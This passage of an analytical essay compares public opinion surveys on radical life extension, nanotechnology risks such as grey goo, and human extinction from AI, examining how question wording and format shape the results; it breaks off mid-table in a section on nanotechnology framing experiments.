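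Respondents were most sharply divided over the statement about the economy. Among those who thought the treatments would be good for society, 70% expected a more productive economy, compared with a quarter of those who thought they would be bad. Yet only 10% of respondents said that having more elderly people was bad for society, and 47% said it made little difference. So either they saw living to 120 as different in kind from ordinary ageing, or they objected more to the treatments than to an older population.

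### What the interviewers left out

None of the questions that Pew released mentions a catastrophe, though the one about natural resources comes closest. Interviewers did not ask about dictators who never age, or about a society that stops changing because the people in top positions never leave them, although Fukuyama had published both arguments more than ten years earlier.

In autumn 2011, Pew Research Center ran two pilot studies with more than 500 telephone interviews, in which people said in their own words what came to mind when they thought about living decades longer. Cary Funk, who led the survey, used their answers to write the questions on subjects such as overpopulation and economic inequality. Because these ordinary harms came from the interviews, it is less likely that the pollsters hid the extreme case from people who might have feared it.

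This is decent evidence about what people think of first, but much weaker evidence that they had considered a permanent tyranny and rejected the idea. A national questionnaire would hardly include a fear that occurred to only three people in 500, and people might still be troubled by a danger they hadn't thought of once they heard about it. Caplan's argument takes several steps, and few people would work through them during a phone call.

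More than half of respondents (54%) had heard nothing about radical life extension before the interview, and only 7% had heard a lot. Of those who had heard nothing, 56% thought it would be bad and 38% thought it would be good, while those who had heard at least a little split almost evenly, 47% to 46%. Learning about the subject may make people more favourable, or people who like the idea may be more likely to read about it.

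Doubt about the technology does not explain the answers either. Only a quarter of respondents thought the average American would live to 120 by 2050, far fewer than the 69% who expected a cure for most cancers. But interviewers had asked what would follow *if* the treatments worked, so people could call them harmful without expecting them, and many did. Of those who thought the treatments would be bad for society, just 16% expected them to arrive by 2050.

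### Australia, Canada and Singapore

Surveys elsewhere suggest that the balance between personal reluctance and fear for society depends on the question. In a telephone survey of 605 Australians by Brad Partridge and colleagues, about 65% supported research into longer life, but only about 35% said they would use the results. A third of the supporters would not use them, though they evidently did not think the research would ruin society. When Canadian researchers surveyed 1,231 people in 2012, 59% supported extending life to as much as 120 years, compared with the 41% of Americans who called it good for society a year later. The gap need not reflect national character, because supporting something is different from predicting that it will be good for society.

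Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey in Singapore. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* analyses answers from 2,003 adults about drugs that might slow ageing. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Between June and August 2024, student interviewers visited 9,781 addresses and offered a questionnaire in the country's four official languages. The final sample was somewhat older and better educated than the population.

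About a third of respondents were willing to take the drugs. The researchers also asked how long people would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever. Around 65% chose more than 60 and up to 90 years. Because this answer covered a 30-year range, it may group together people with very different preferences, such as living to 61 or to 89. Only about 8% wanted to live past 120, compared with nearly 80% in an American study whose respondents were also promised good health.

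One question was directly about harm to society. Respondents rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that if most people took the drugs there would be "too many old people to take care of". The average was 2.83, slightly towards disagreement. The average was higher, at 3.62, for the statement that the drugs would be very expensive.

The researchers then used a statistical model to see which beliefs predicted willingness to take the drugs. The strongest predictor by far was the belief that the drugs would improve one's health. With the other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in that belief went with a rise of 0.53 standard deviations in willingness. The same rise in the belief that the drugs would do one's health more harm than good went with a fall of 0.14 standard deviations, and the same rise in ethical concern went with a fall of 0.05.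 How long people wanted to live made no detectable difference.

People who expected the drugs to leave the country with too many old people were slightly more willing to take them, by 0.09, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that respondents may have reasoned that a drug with this effect must work. They also say the wording may have confused people. Either way, the result gives no sign that people turned the drugs down out of concern for society.

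However, the study is a poor test of opinion about radical life extension. Before answering, respondents read that certain medicines for conditions such as type 2 diabetes could help people to "optimize health", that they were safe for most people, and that serious side effects were rare. The text did not mention longer life and gave respondents no reason to think about dangers such as rulers who never die, so their mild answers are little evidence of how Singaporeans would judge a world where people live to 150.

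### Longer lives or more lives

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) briefly describes a small, unpublished British study by Savulescu, Brian Earp and colleagues. They asked 198 members of the public to choose between a possible future world with fewer people who lived longer and one with more people who had shorter lives. The study did not mention life-extending medicine. The last column of the table multiplies population by lifespan.

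| Fewer, longer lives | More, shorter lives | Years lived in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million people living 100 years: 69% | 64 million living 75 years: 31% | 200 million against 4.8 billion |
| 2 million people living 200 years: 52% | 64 million living 100 years: 48% | 400 million against 6.4 billion |
| 2 million people living 200 years: 36% | 8 million living 150 years: 64% | 400 million against 1.2 billion |

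In the first choice, most respondents gave up 62 million lives so that the remaining 2 million people could each live another 25 years. Savulescu reports that the preference for length began to reverse at about 150 years. This is clearest between the second and third rows, where the larger population shrinks from 64 million to 8 million but support for it rises from 48% to 64%, because its members live to 150 instead of 100. Respondents seem to have cared much more about whether lives were long enough than about how many there were. With only 198 respondents, the margin of error is about seven points, so the second row is effectively a tie.

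Crowding is unlikely to explain these choices unless respondents were picturing a single country the size of Britain, since even 64 million people would be less than 1% of the present world population. If the result holds up in a larger study, it suggests that people have no objection to a society where everyone lives to 120. The hostility that Pew found would then have more to do with how the extra years come about, who gets them, and how they affect an already full world. Americans in 2013 may also have differed from these Britons in other ways.

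Respondents in the British study were willing to accept a drastic and unfamiliar arrangement when someone described it to them. This is some reason to think that people would also give considered answers to a question about permanent tyranny. But the study cannot show whether respondents had thought about a disaster, because neither of the worlds it described was one.

### Opinions about an unfamiliar word

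Nanotechnology was even harder to poll people about, because many did not know what it was. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) reviewed surveys from North America, Europe and elsewhere. It drew partly on a meta-analysis by Terre Satterfield and colleagues, which combined the results of 22 earlier surveys and found that about half of respondents said they had no familiarity with nanotechnology. In annual American polls of about 1,000 people, the share who had heard nothing at all about it was 42% in both 2006 and 2007, 49% in 2008 and 37% in 2009. By 2010, manufacturers were advertising nanotechnology in more than 1,000 consumer products.

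People who had heard the word "nanotechnology" were often unable to say what it meant. *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005), which reviewed 20 documents for a network of science museums, found that no more than about 20% of adults could offer some sort of definition. In one survey of a non-random sample of 1,500 people aged 6 to 74, some thought "nano" was a Spanish word or a name for a grandmother.

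On average, about half of the people in the surveys that Besley reviewed had no opinion on whether nanotechnology would do more good or harm. Most of the others expected more good than harm. In an early European survey, 29% thought nanotechnology would improve their way of life over the next 20 years, 6% thought it would make things worse, 12% expected no effect, and 53% said they did not know enough to answer.

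Since so few respondents had a clear idea of nanotechnology, many were judging whatever the interviewer had just told them. Flagg collected the definitions that researchers read out, and they cover different things. One described working "atom by atom to build new structures, materials, and machines", which is close to Drexler's molecular nanotechnology. Another described manipulating tiny molecules in ways that could lead to extremely small computers or improve existing materials, which is closer to nanomaterials.

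Other results also suggest that people were not weighing nanotechnology's particular dangers. According to Besley, a person's attitude to science in general was one of the most consistent predictors of their opinion, and trust in scientists, regulators or business leaders often mattered too. The legal scholar Dan Kahan reached a similar view from his own survey, telling the Nanotechnology Project that people who know little about nanotechnology go with their gut instinct, which usually reflects how they feel about other issues such as nuclear power. Such people may say the benefits outweigh the risks without ever having thought of a specific risk.

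People who viewed nanotechnology favourably did not always favour its products. The psychologist Michael Siegrist found that people preferred an ordinary food to one that nanotechnology had made healthier. They resemble the Australians who supported research into longer life but did not want the treatment. Both groups seem to apply a stricter standard to what goes into their bodies than to what scientists should be allowed to study.

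### Privacy, particles and nanobots

In early 2004, before Drexler publicly dismissed grey goo, the political scientist Michael Cobb and his colleagues at North Carolina State University were among the first to give a national sample of Americans a list of nanotechnology's dangers.

Researchers telephoned 1,536 adults, and 80% said they were not worried about nanotechnology (The Washington Times, 2004). The researchers also asked which of five risks was most important to avoid. Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) lists the percentage who chose each risk. The percentages add up to 101% because of rounding.

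| Most important risk to avoid | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy through surveillance | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Nanoparticles building up in the human body | 19% |
| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
| Uncontrollable spread of self-replicating nanobots | 12% |

At least one major survey included runaway machines in its list of risks, and they came last, with 12% of respondents choosing them. If people had picked at random, each risk would have received about 20%, so confusion alone does not explain the low share, and respondents preferred the other answers.

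The reason is less clear. People would have chosen another risk if they thought nanobots were impossible, or possible but easy to stop. The wording may also have mattered, because someone new to the subject would not learn from "uncontrollable spread" that the machines might consume the living world.

Bostrom considered an arms race one of nanotechnology's gravest dangers, and twice as many respondents chose it as chose nanobots. Together, the arms race and nanobots received 36%, nearly double the share for particles in the body. The public had not shifted its concern from robots to toxicology, as commentators had. Its main concern was surveillance, which had played little part in the dispute between Joy, Drexler and Smalley. Scientists' concerns were closer to those of the later commentators. In two American surveys that Nanowerk (2007) described, scientists worried more than the public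 about pollution and new health problems, and less about privacy and jobs.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, was delighted with the results. Its president, Christine Peterson, said they showed that the public had understood its message that deliberate abuse was a far bigger issue than accidents with nanobots. That reading is generous, because few of the respondents had probably followed the institute's arguments about accident and abuse. On three true-or-false questions about nanotechnology, they got an average of one right, according to Flagg. Guessing would have produced an average of one and a half, although people who said they did not know may have lowered the score.

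It is uncertain how many people had heard of runaway nanomachines. Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* describes grey goo as the concern that had drawn the most attention in the popular press. The Washington Times likewise said that nanotechnology's dangers had received more publicity than its benefits, and called it surprising that Americans still liked it. But the media studies in Besley's review found that coverage was sparse and mostly about progress, so grey goo could easily have dominated the frightening stories and still reached few people. In 2002, visitors to a Chicago science museum did name nanobots among the applications they knew best, but such visitors are not typical of the public, and they may have known about nanobots without knowing that they might get out of control.

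### Asking about extinction

In 2001, the sociologist William Bainbridge asked people on the internet whether they agreed that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species", a phrase from the subtitle of Joy's essay. Only 9% agreed, while more than 57% agreed that human beings would benefit greatly from nanotechnology.

This is the closest any of these surveys came to asking about human extinction, and the result counts against the idea that people seemed calm only because nobody had raised the possibility. The 9% probably overstates the fear of nanotechnology, since anyone alarmed by robots or engineered viruses could agree with the same statement. But the 3,909 respondents were volunteers, as Flagg notes, and people who volunteered for an online survey about technology in 2001 were probably unusually fond of it. The result is also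 a quarter of a century old. People who would have dismissed the statement then might hesitate to do so now because of developments in AI, even if their opinion of nanotechnology hasn't changed.

At least twice, surveys on nanotechnology let people choose the extreme case, and few did. This does not mean they had weighed it. Someone who first hears of nanobots from an interviewer, and has a few seconds to compare them with spy cameras, is giving a first impression. A better test would be to let people study the subject and then ask them again.

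In 2008, Cobb and his colleague Patrick Hamlett held a citizens' forum on human enhancement at sites in six American states. Participants discussed nanotechnology and other ways of improving human abilities, a subject close to life extension. NC State's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* reports that 82% of participants were at least somewhat certain before deliberating that the benefits outweighed the risks, and 66% still were afterwards. Weighing the dangers made people take them more seriously, so some of their earlier confidence had come from not having thought about them.

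## Surveys on artificial intelligence and human extinction

Pollsters rarely mentioned extinction when they asked about nanotechnology or longer lives. They have asked about extinction from AI many times since early 2023, and the share of people who seem to fear it ranges from 4% to 73% across polls. Events explain only part of that range, because American polls from the first four months of 2023 varied from 4% to 55%.

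### One fear, four measurements

In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, YouGov asked American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans to pick the single most likely cause of extinction from a list, and only 4% picked AI. In Britain, YouGov (2023) let people choose up to three causes, and 17% included AI, up from 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. A year later, *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked people to name three causes without giving them a list, and 9% mentioned AI.

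| Poll | Who answered | What the pollsters asked | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 American adults | How concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% |
| YouGov, 2023 | British adults | The most likely causes of human extinction, up to three from a list | 17% |
| Elsey and Moss, July–August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", in people's own words | 9% |
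| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 American adults | "Which of the following do you think is most likely to cause human extinction?" | 4% |

One person could give answers that fit all four results. Suppose a woman thinks nuclear war has a 20% chance of ending humanity, climate change 16% and AI 15%. She would probably say she is concerned about AI, and she would tick it as one of three causes. If she could choose only one, she would choose nuclear war, and the pollster would count her among the 96% who did not pick AI. Whether she would write AI down unprompted depends on what comes to mind first.

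Her 15% is close to the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 in an earlier American survey mentioned by Elsey and Moss, although the most common answer in that survey was about 1%. But such estimates depend heavily on the survey's format, as the responses of graduates surveyed alongside the forecasting tournament showed, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

Of the four formats, the concern question makes it easiest for people to express concern about AI, since they don't have to choose between dangers, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" could refer to probability, severity or worry, so its researchers asked about likelihood and daily worry separately. They estimated that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In daily life, 28% worried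 a fair amount or more about AI's negative effects of any kind.

When YouGov asked how likely AI was to end humanity, without setting a time limit, 44% called it at least somewhat likely. The answer scales differ, so the labels may explain part of the gap between 22% and 44%. But when YouGov asked about extinction from any cause on a single scale, the share who thought it at least somewhat likely still rose with the time frame, from 18% within a decade to 51% within a millennium. Some people who say AI is likely to end humanity may be thinking of a time long after their own deaths.

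Single-choice questions have a different weakness. They don't record second choices, so AI could be the second choice of half the country and still finish last. Small changes in wording may also matter a good deal. *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad* (El Baz and Park, 2023) reports a September 2023 survey in which 3,242 Americans chose the most concerning of five threats to humanity. AI was chosen by 14%, more than three times the share that had called it the most likely cause of extinction in April. But the 2023 extinction statement came out between the two surveys, and the samples differed, so wording may not fully explain the difference.

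Some changes in wording make little difference. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it included the fears expressed in the open letter, and 60% when it also quoted the letter's critics.

### Naming the danger

After YouGov published its April poll, people complained that the poll's earlier questions had primed the answers. Respondents had first considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then read about "profound risks to society and humanity". To check, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 American citizens. This time it began with extinction in general, listed AI alongside eight other causes, and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, which 10% did. The share concerned about AI was again 46%, so the priming had apparently not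 mattered much.

In the new order, the survey first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. Then 46% said they were concerned that AI would cause it, and 66% said the same about nuclear weapons. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear that humanity will end. YouGov concluded that mentioning a cause makes people more likely to express concern, and described this as an example of the conjunction fallacy.

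For AI, the excess is only three points, about the size of the poll's margin of error. The evidence for the effect comes from nuclear weapons and world war, where the excess is 23 points. Everyone also answered the general question first, so going through a list of disasters may have made people gloomier. YouGov would have had to randomize the order of the questions to rule that out.

The British surveys support the same conclusion. Elsey and Moss noticed that nearly all the people they surveyed named three causes, while YouGov's respondents picked about two each from the list. The extra answers should have raised the share for every danger, and they probably help explain why climate change rose from 38% on the list to 58% in people's own words, and pandemics from 29% to 37%. Yet AI's share fell by almost half. Similar surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, found that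 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI unprompted.

Elsey and Moss offer two guesses about why. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but feel silly writing it down. Rethink Priorities tried to measure this kind of embarrassment in 2023 by asking Americans how many *other* people believed that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while 9% said they believed it themselves. People may have been slightly reluctant to admit the belief, or they may be bad at guessing what others think.

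### Behind nuclear war, climate change and disease

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) polled 1,128 American citizens that August, using the same three-choice format as the British poll. AI came fifth of eleven named causes, with 16%. The table compares this poll with the earlier ones. The figures for Elsey and Moss use slightly broader categories, which combine nuclear war with other weapons of mass destruction, and asteroids with other cosmic events.

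| Poll and question | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | Asteroid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023: at least somewhat concerned | 66% | 52% | 53% | 37% | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023: single likeliest cause | 42% | 27% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023: up to three likeliest causes | 55% | 38% | 29% | 20% | 17% |
| El Baz and Park, US, September 2023: most concerning threat | 37% | 30% | 16% | 5% at most | 14% |
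| Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024: three causes, unprompted | 42% | 58% | 37% | 25% | 9% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025: up to three likeliest causes | 55% | 34% | 26% | 22% | 16% |

The public ranks AI below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics in every row, whatever the format. Specialists and superforecasters, by contrast, put AI well ahead of nuclear war as a cause of extinction.

Asteroids rank above AI in all four polls that ask which danger is likely to cause extinction, but AI ranks above asteroids in both polls that ask which is concerning. People seem to find an asteroid easier to believe in, perhaps because they know what happened to the dinosaurs, but find AI more troubling. This is what we would expect if people judge how likely a danger is separately from how much it worries them, and it means that a ranking by likelihood will understate how much AI bothers people.

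None of these lists included nanotechnology. Nor does the list in RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, which covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. YouGov's 2025 list included dying bees (11%), a zombie apocalypse (3%) and an alien invasion (2%), but not grey goo. The British respondents who wrote their own answers could have mentioned nanomachines. Elsey and Moss had a category for aliens but none for nanotechnology, which suggests that few if any respondents did, though any mentions could have been counted under general technology.

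Even if a pollster added grey goo to the list, we would learn little from a low score. When 3% of people choose zombies, some of them are presumably joking or clicking at random, and a 3% share for nanomachines might come entirely from such answers.

None of the lists included longer lives either. Elsey and Moss did have a category for overpopulation, which is the most familiar objection to life extension. At least some people may therefore see crowding as a possible cause of extinction and not only as a social problem, though they would not necessarily blame medicine for it.

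### Fear of AI and fear of the end

These polls partly measure how concerned people are about extinction from any cause, not just AI. In the YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction it asked about, including aliens and universal infertility, while 17% were not concerned about any of them.

The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues studied this general expectation of disaster in *End of world beliefs are common*, a survey of 1,409 American adults from several religious groups or none. Nearly one in three thought the world would end in their lifetime. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the researchers randomly assigned each person to consider one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. People who thought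 the end was near rated their assigned risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. People who expected God to end the world were less willing to support such measures.

The study does not rank AI against other dangers, because each person judged only one kind of risk. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) shows that the technological kind combined AI with disinformation. The study is more useful as a warning about polls in general. If belief in a coming end makes every danger look worse, concern about AI could rise because the public has become gloomier. "The end of the world" is also broader than extinction. Billet told DW that some respondents meant the collapse of civilisation, or a transformation that leads to utopia. In 2023, only about one Briton in ten expected a human extinction event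 in their lifetime.

Age differences are similarly ambiguous. YouGov found that 60% of Americans under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But the gap was just as wide (62% against 29%) when YouGov asked about extinction in general, before mentioning AI. Young people were also more concerned about asteroids and aliens, though not about nuclear weapons or world war.

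Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This difference is harder to attribute to general pessimism, because the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons. The affect heuristic predicts that users would be less concerned about AI than non-users. Frequent users were probably younger, which may account for some of the gap, and people who used AI often in April 2023 may also have followed news about it closely.

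### How the format changes which party looks worried

In El Baz and Park's survey, 22% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats called AI the most concerning threat to humanity. The political gap was much smaller when YouGov had people rate AI on its own that year, with 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals concerned that it would end humanity.

Much of the discrepancy comes from climate change. Half of the Democrats in El Baz and Park's survey chose it as the most concerning threat, and so could not choose AI, compared with only 9% of Republicans. Among respondents who did not choose climate change, 14% of Democrats (7 ÷ 50) and 24% of Republicans (22 ÷ 91) chose AI, which reduces the gap from threefold to less than twofold. Elsey and Moss suspected something similar in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to mention AI, although AI was not in the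 party's manifesto. Reform voters seldom mentioned climate change, which left them room to name another threat.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) found that concern has since risen to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%. In the three-choice poll of August 2025, Republicans were still more likely than Democrats to pick AI, by 18% to 12%. Opinion may have shifted in the year between the polls, but the difference in format alone could explain the opposite results.

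### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Of the respondents, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

To find out why people disagreed with the CAIS statement, Rethink Priorities asked another 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who rejected the statement. One explanation could contain several reasons.

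| Reason | Share of the 342 | What people wrote, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | Climate change will get us first |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments that misuse AI are the real danger |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | A machine does only what people program it to do |
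| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace it |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | It has no consciousness or emotions |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | Worriers watch too many films |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | It could not physically kill anyone |

Only about ten people called the idea science fiction. This is surprising, because campaigners often worry about sounding like a film plot and commentators dismissed grey goo as science fiction. The count is probably too low, since the researchers recorded only what people explicitly wrote, and someone who wrote that AI will never cause extinction may well have had *The Terminator* in mind. Even so, all the reasons that amount to "it won't happen" (no extinction, human control, no capability, science fiction and no body) add up to at most 41%, and less if anyone gave two of them.

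Objections about priority and timing were more common. Of the 342, 7.9% said both that other problems mattered more and that AI was not yet a threat, so about 50% gave at least one of these reasons (36.0 + 21.6 − 7.9). Some of these people rejected the comparison but evidently accepted that AI might become dangerous. One thought that it was not near the necessary level "yet. Maybe in a few years". Another respondent who rejected the comparison wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad".

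Naming nuclear war and pandemics in the statement encouraged that reply, so people might have raised more objections of other kinds without the comparison. People may also not know why they disagree, and may come up with a respectable reason afterwards. The sample was not representative. Still, the finding fits the rankings, in which many people consider AI a real danger but few consider it the greatest.

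Many of those who said "not yet" treated this as reason enough not to act, without explaining why there would be time to act later. One had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that humanity still existed 39 years later. These answers are the most likely to have changed since 2023, because they depended on how weak AI was at the time.

### Likely, but not a priority

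Although 59% of Americans think that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, this mostly doesn't influence how they vote. The American magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

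Voters who didn't choose AI may still care a great deal about it, because the question allowed them only two issues. People can agree that any number of things should be a priority, but to put AI in their top two they have to leave out an issue like the cost of living or health care. When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 about contingency plans, a question that does not force a choice, 64% wanted the government to prepare for threats from robots and AI, up from 27% in 2016. But 62% also wanted plans for meteorites. Many people seem to want somebody in government to deal with AI, without wanting to think about it much themselves.

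Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argues that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares AI with abortion, where little in the polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 indicated how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. He also notes that voters in his poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers have the most contact with AI.

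His explanation is plausible but, judging by his own figures, seems incomplete. About 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so without ranking AI as a top issue. That leaves only about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Another 4% ranked AI as a top issue without thinking extinction likely, which is about 5% of the 73% who did not expect it. Rounding makes the 7% and 5% rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to rank AI as a top issue. About two thirds of the voters who ranked it that way must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

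Rethink Priorities found in April 2023 that how much people worried about AI from day to day depended more on whether they expected it to do net harm than on whether they expected it to cause extinction. The researchers suggested that losing a job is easier to picture than extinction, and that people feel they can do something about it. YouGov asked Britons in 2023 what first came to mind when they thought about AI, and 52% mentioned everyday matters such as jobs, while 17% mentioned an apocalypse.

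Many of the 27% may also have lacked a firm belief. A voter who says in a survey that extinction is likely may never have considered the question before. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that polls on such a new subject risk collecting "pseudo-opinions". Or voters may have been thinking of the distant future, in which case it is sensible to put immediate concerns such as rent first.

Daily worry about AI has grown from a low level. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults and estimated that 56% worried only a little or not at all, down from 72% two years earlier. Respondents who agreed that AI poses severe dangers also tended to agree that developers should attend to problems such as bias and privacy, although commentators often present these as rival concerns.

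### After the summer of 2026

By September 2026, people had much more information for judging the dangers of AI, including the attack on Hugging Face and calls by the heads of AI companies for a slower pace. Three large American polls followed within weeks.

The firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% answered "almost certain", 20% said the risk was significant and 26% said it was moderate. Politico added these together and reported that 63% say AI could destroy humanity one day, a line quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The first two answers total 37% overall, 43% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 34% among Trump voters.

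Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, reports the highest figure, with 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. YouGov's 2023 figure of 46% came from a question with a much stronger claim, that AI "will cause the end of the human race", so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how far opinion has moved. Monmouth University's question was closer to Quinnipiac's. It asked how worried people were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In early 2023, 55% were very or somewhat worried, up from 44% in 2015. If the Monmouth and Quinnipiac questions are comparable, concern has grown by about 18 points since early 2023.

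None of this shows that the increase happened in the summer, because the pollsters did not ask the same question about extinction just before July and again afterwards, let alone ask the same people. The closest comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both March and September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. The incidents may have affected fears for humanity without affecting expectations about daily life, but there was no general turn against AI. Even if fear of extinction did jump, it would be hard to separate the effect of the attack from that of the warnings, which were in the news during Politico's fieldwork.

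In two polls, more people worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, in a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most people worried about AI acting on its own, but even more worried about misuse. If the Hugging Face attack had shaped people's fears, we might expect AI acting on its own to worry them most.

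Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that about half of Politico's respondents thought the company heads who warned that AI could destroy humanity sincerely believed it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the same executives, so some people must believe the warning but distrust those who give it.

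Support for a pause does not seem to have risen sharply since April 2023. That month, Rethink Priorities gave people an argument for each side and found 51% for a six-month pause and 25% against. In Politico's later poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue, but that pause had no end date, which makes it a bigger step. CBS News found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it, and in Quinnipiac's poll, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

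## Framing experiments on nanotechnology and life extension

Two polls with different wording usually also differ in who answered and what was in the news, so the wording may not explain why their results differ. Randomised experiments rule out these other explanations. Researchers ran several on nanotechnology in the 2000s, when few people knew much about it and many scientists feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. There is much less evidence on life extension.

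Most of these experiments do not test for a framing effect in the strict sense, because the groups also learned different facts. A difference in their answers could be a sensible response to those facts.

### Named dangers and vague ones

*Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (Cobb 2005) reports an experiment within the 2004 telephone survey that asked Americans to pick the most important of five risks. According to Flagg, interviewers defined nanotechnology as manipulating materials at the level of atoms and molecules. Some respondents also heard about particular risks, particular benefits or the merits of science in general. The experiment measured whether respondents expected the risks to outweigh the benefits or the reverse.

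Specific risks and benefits changed opinion more than general claims about science did. According to the summary of the results in *Framing effects on risk perception of nanotechnology* (Schütz and Wiedemann, 2008), more people expected the risks to outweigh the benefits after hearing about health risks, or about several economic and environmental risks together. A negative description that named no specific risk had no effect. A list of benefits shifted opinion the other way, almost as strongly as risks did.

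Cobb called the changes "not especially large". Overall, 40% of respondents expected more benefits than risks, 38% thought the two about equal and 22% expected more risks, so a modest shift would still have left this last group in the minority. He and a colleague also found that people's hope, worry and views of science best predicted their answers, while their knowledge of nanotechnology mattered little.

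In a 2011 paper, *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies*, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen found that adding a scientific finding to an argument did little to increase its effect on opinion. Their experiments covered genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. Some participants read a bare argument, for instance that nanotubes might harm health. Others read the argument with a finding attached, such as that mice injected with large amounts of nanotubes reacted as they do to asbestos. Facts in general had no more influence on opinion than background factors such as people's values.

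Together, the two studies suggest that people respond to a danger they can identify, and that evidence for it makes little difference. If so, a campaigner who warns that a technology may be like asbestos would persuade few more people by citing research.

### Who stands to gain

Schütz and Wiedemann varied how they described nanotechnology's benefits and its effects on business, neither of which has an obvious connection with danger. In March 2005, they gave 194 people in Innsbruck, mostly students, the same short introduction to nanotechnology. Each person then read a passage about one of three benefits: new medicines, a growing market for consumer products, or cleaner and more energy-saving materials. Each also read one of two passages about business, which said either that nanotechnology would make multinationals such as IBM even more powerful or that it would help small and medium-sized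 companies compete with them.

That made six combinations, with about 32 people reading each. Everyone then rated the likelihood of six scenarios from 0% (cannot happen) to 100% (will happen). The table gives each comparison's p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the passages had no effect.

| Scenario | Type of benefit | Type of company |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless materials become toxic as nanoparticles | 0.259 | 0.021 |
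| Nanoparticles add substantially to environmental damage | 0.785 | 0.001 |
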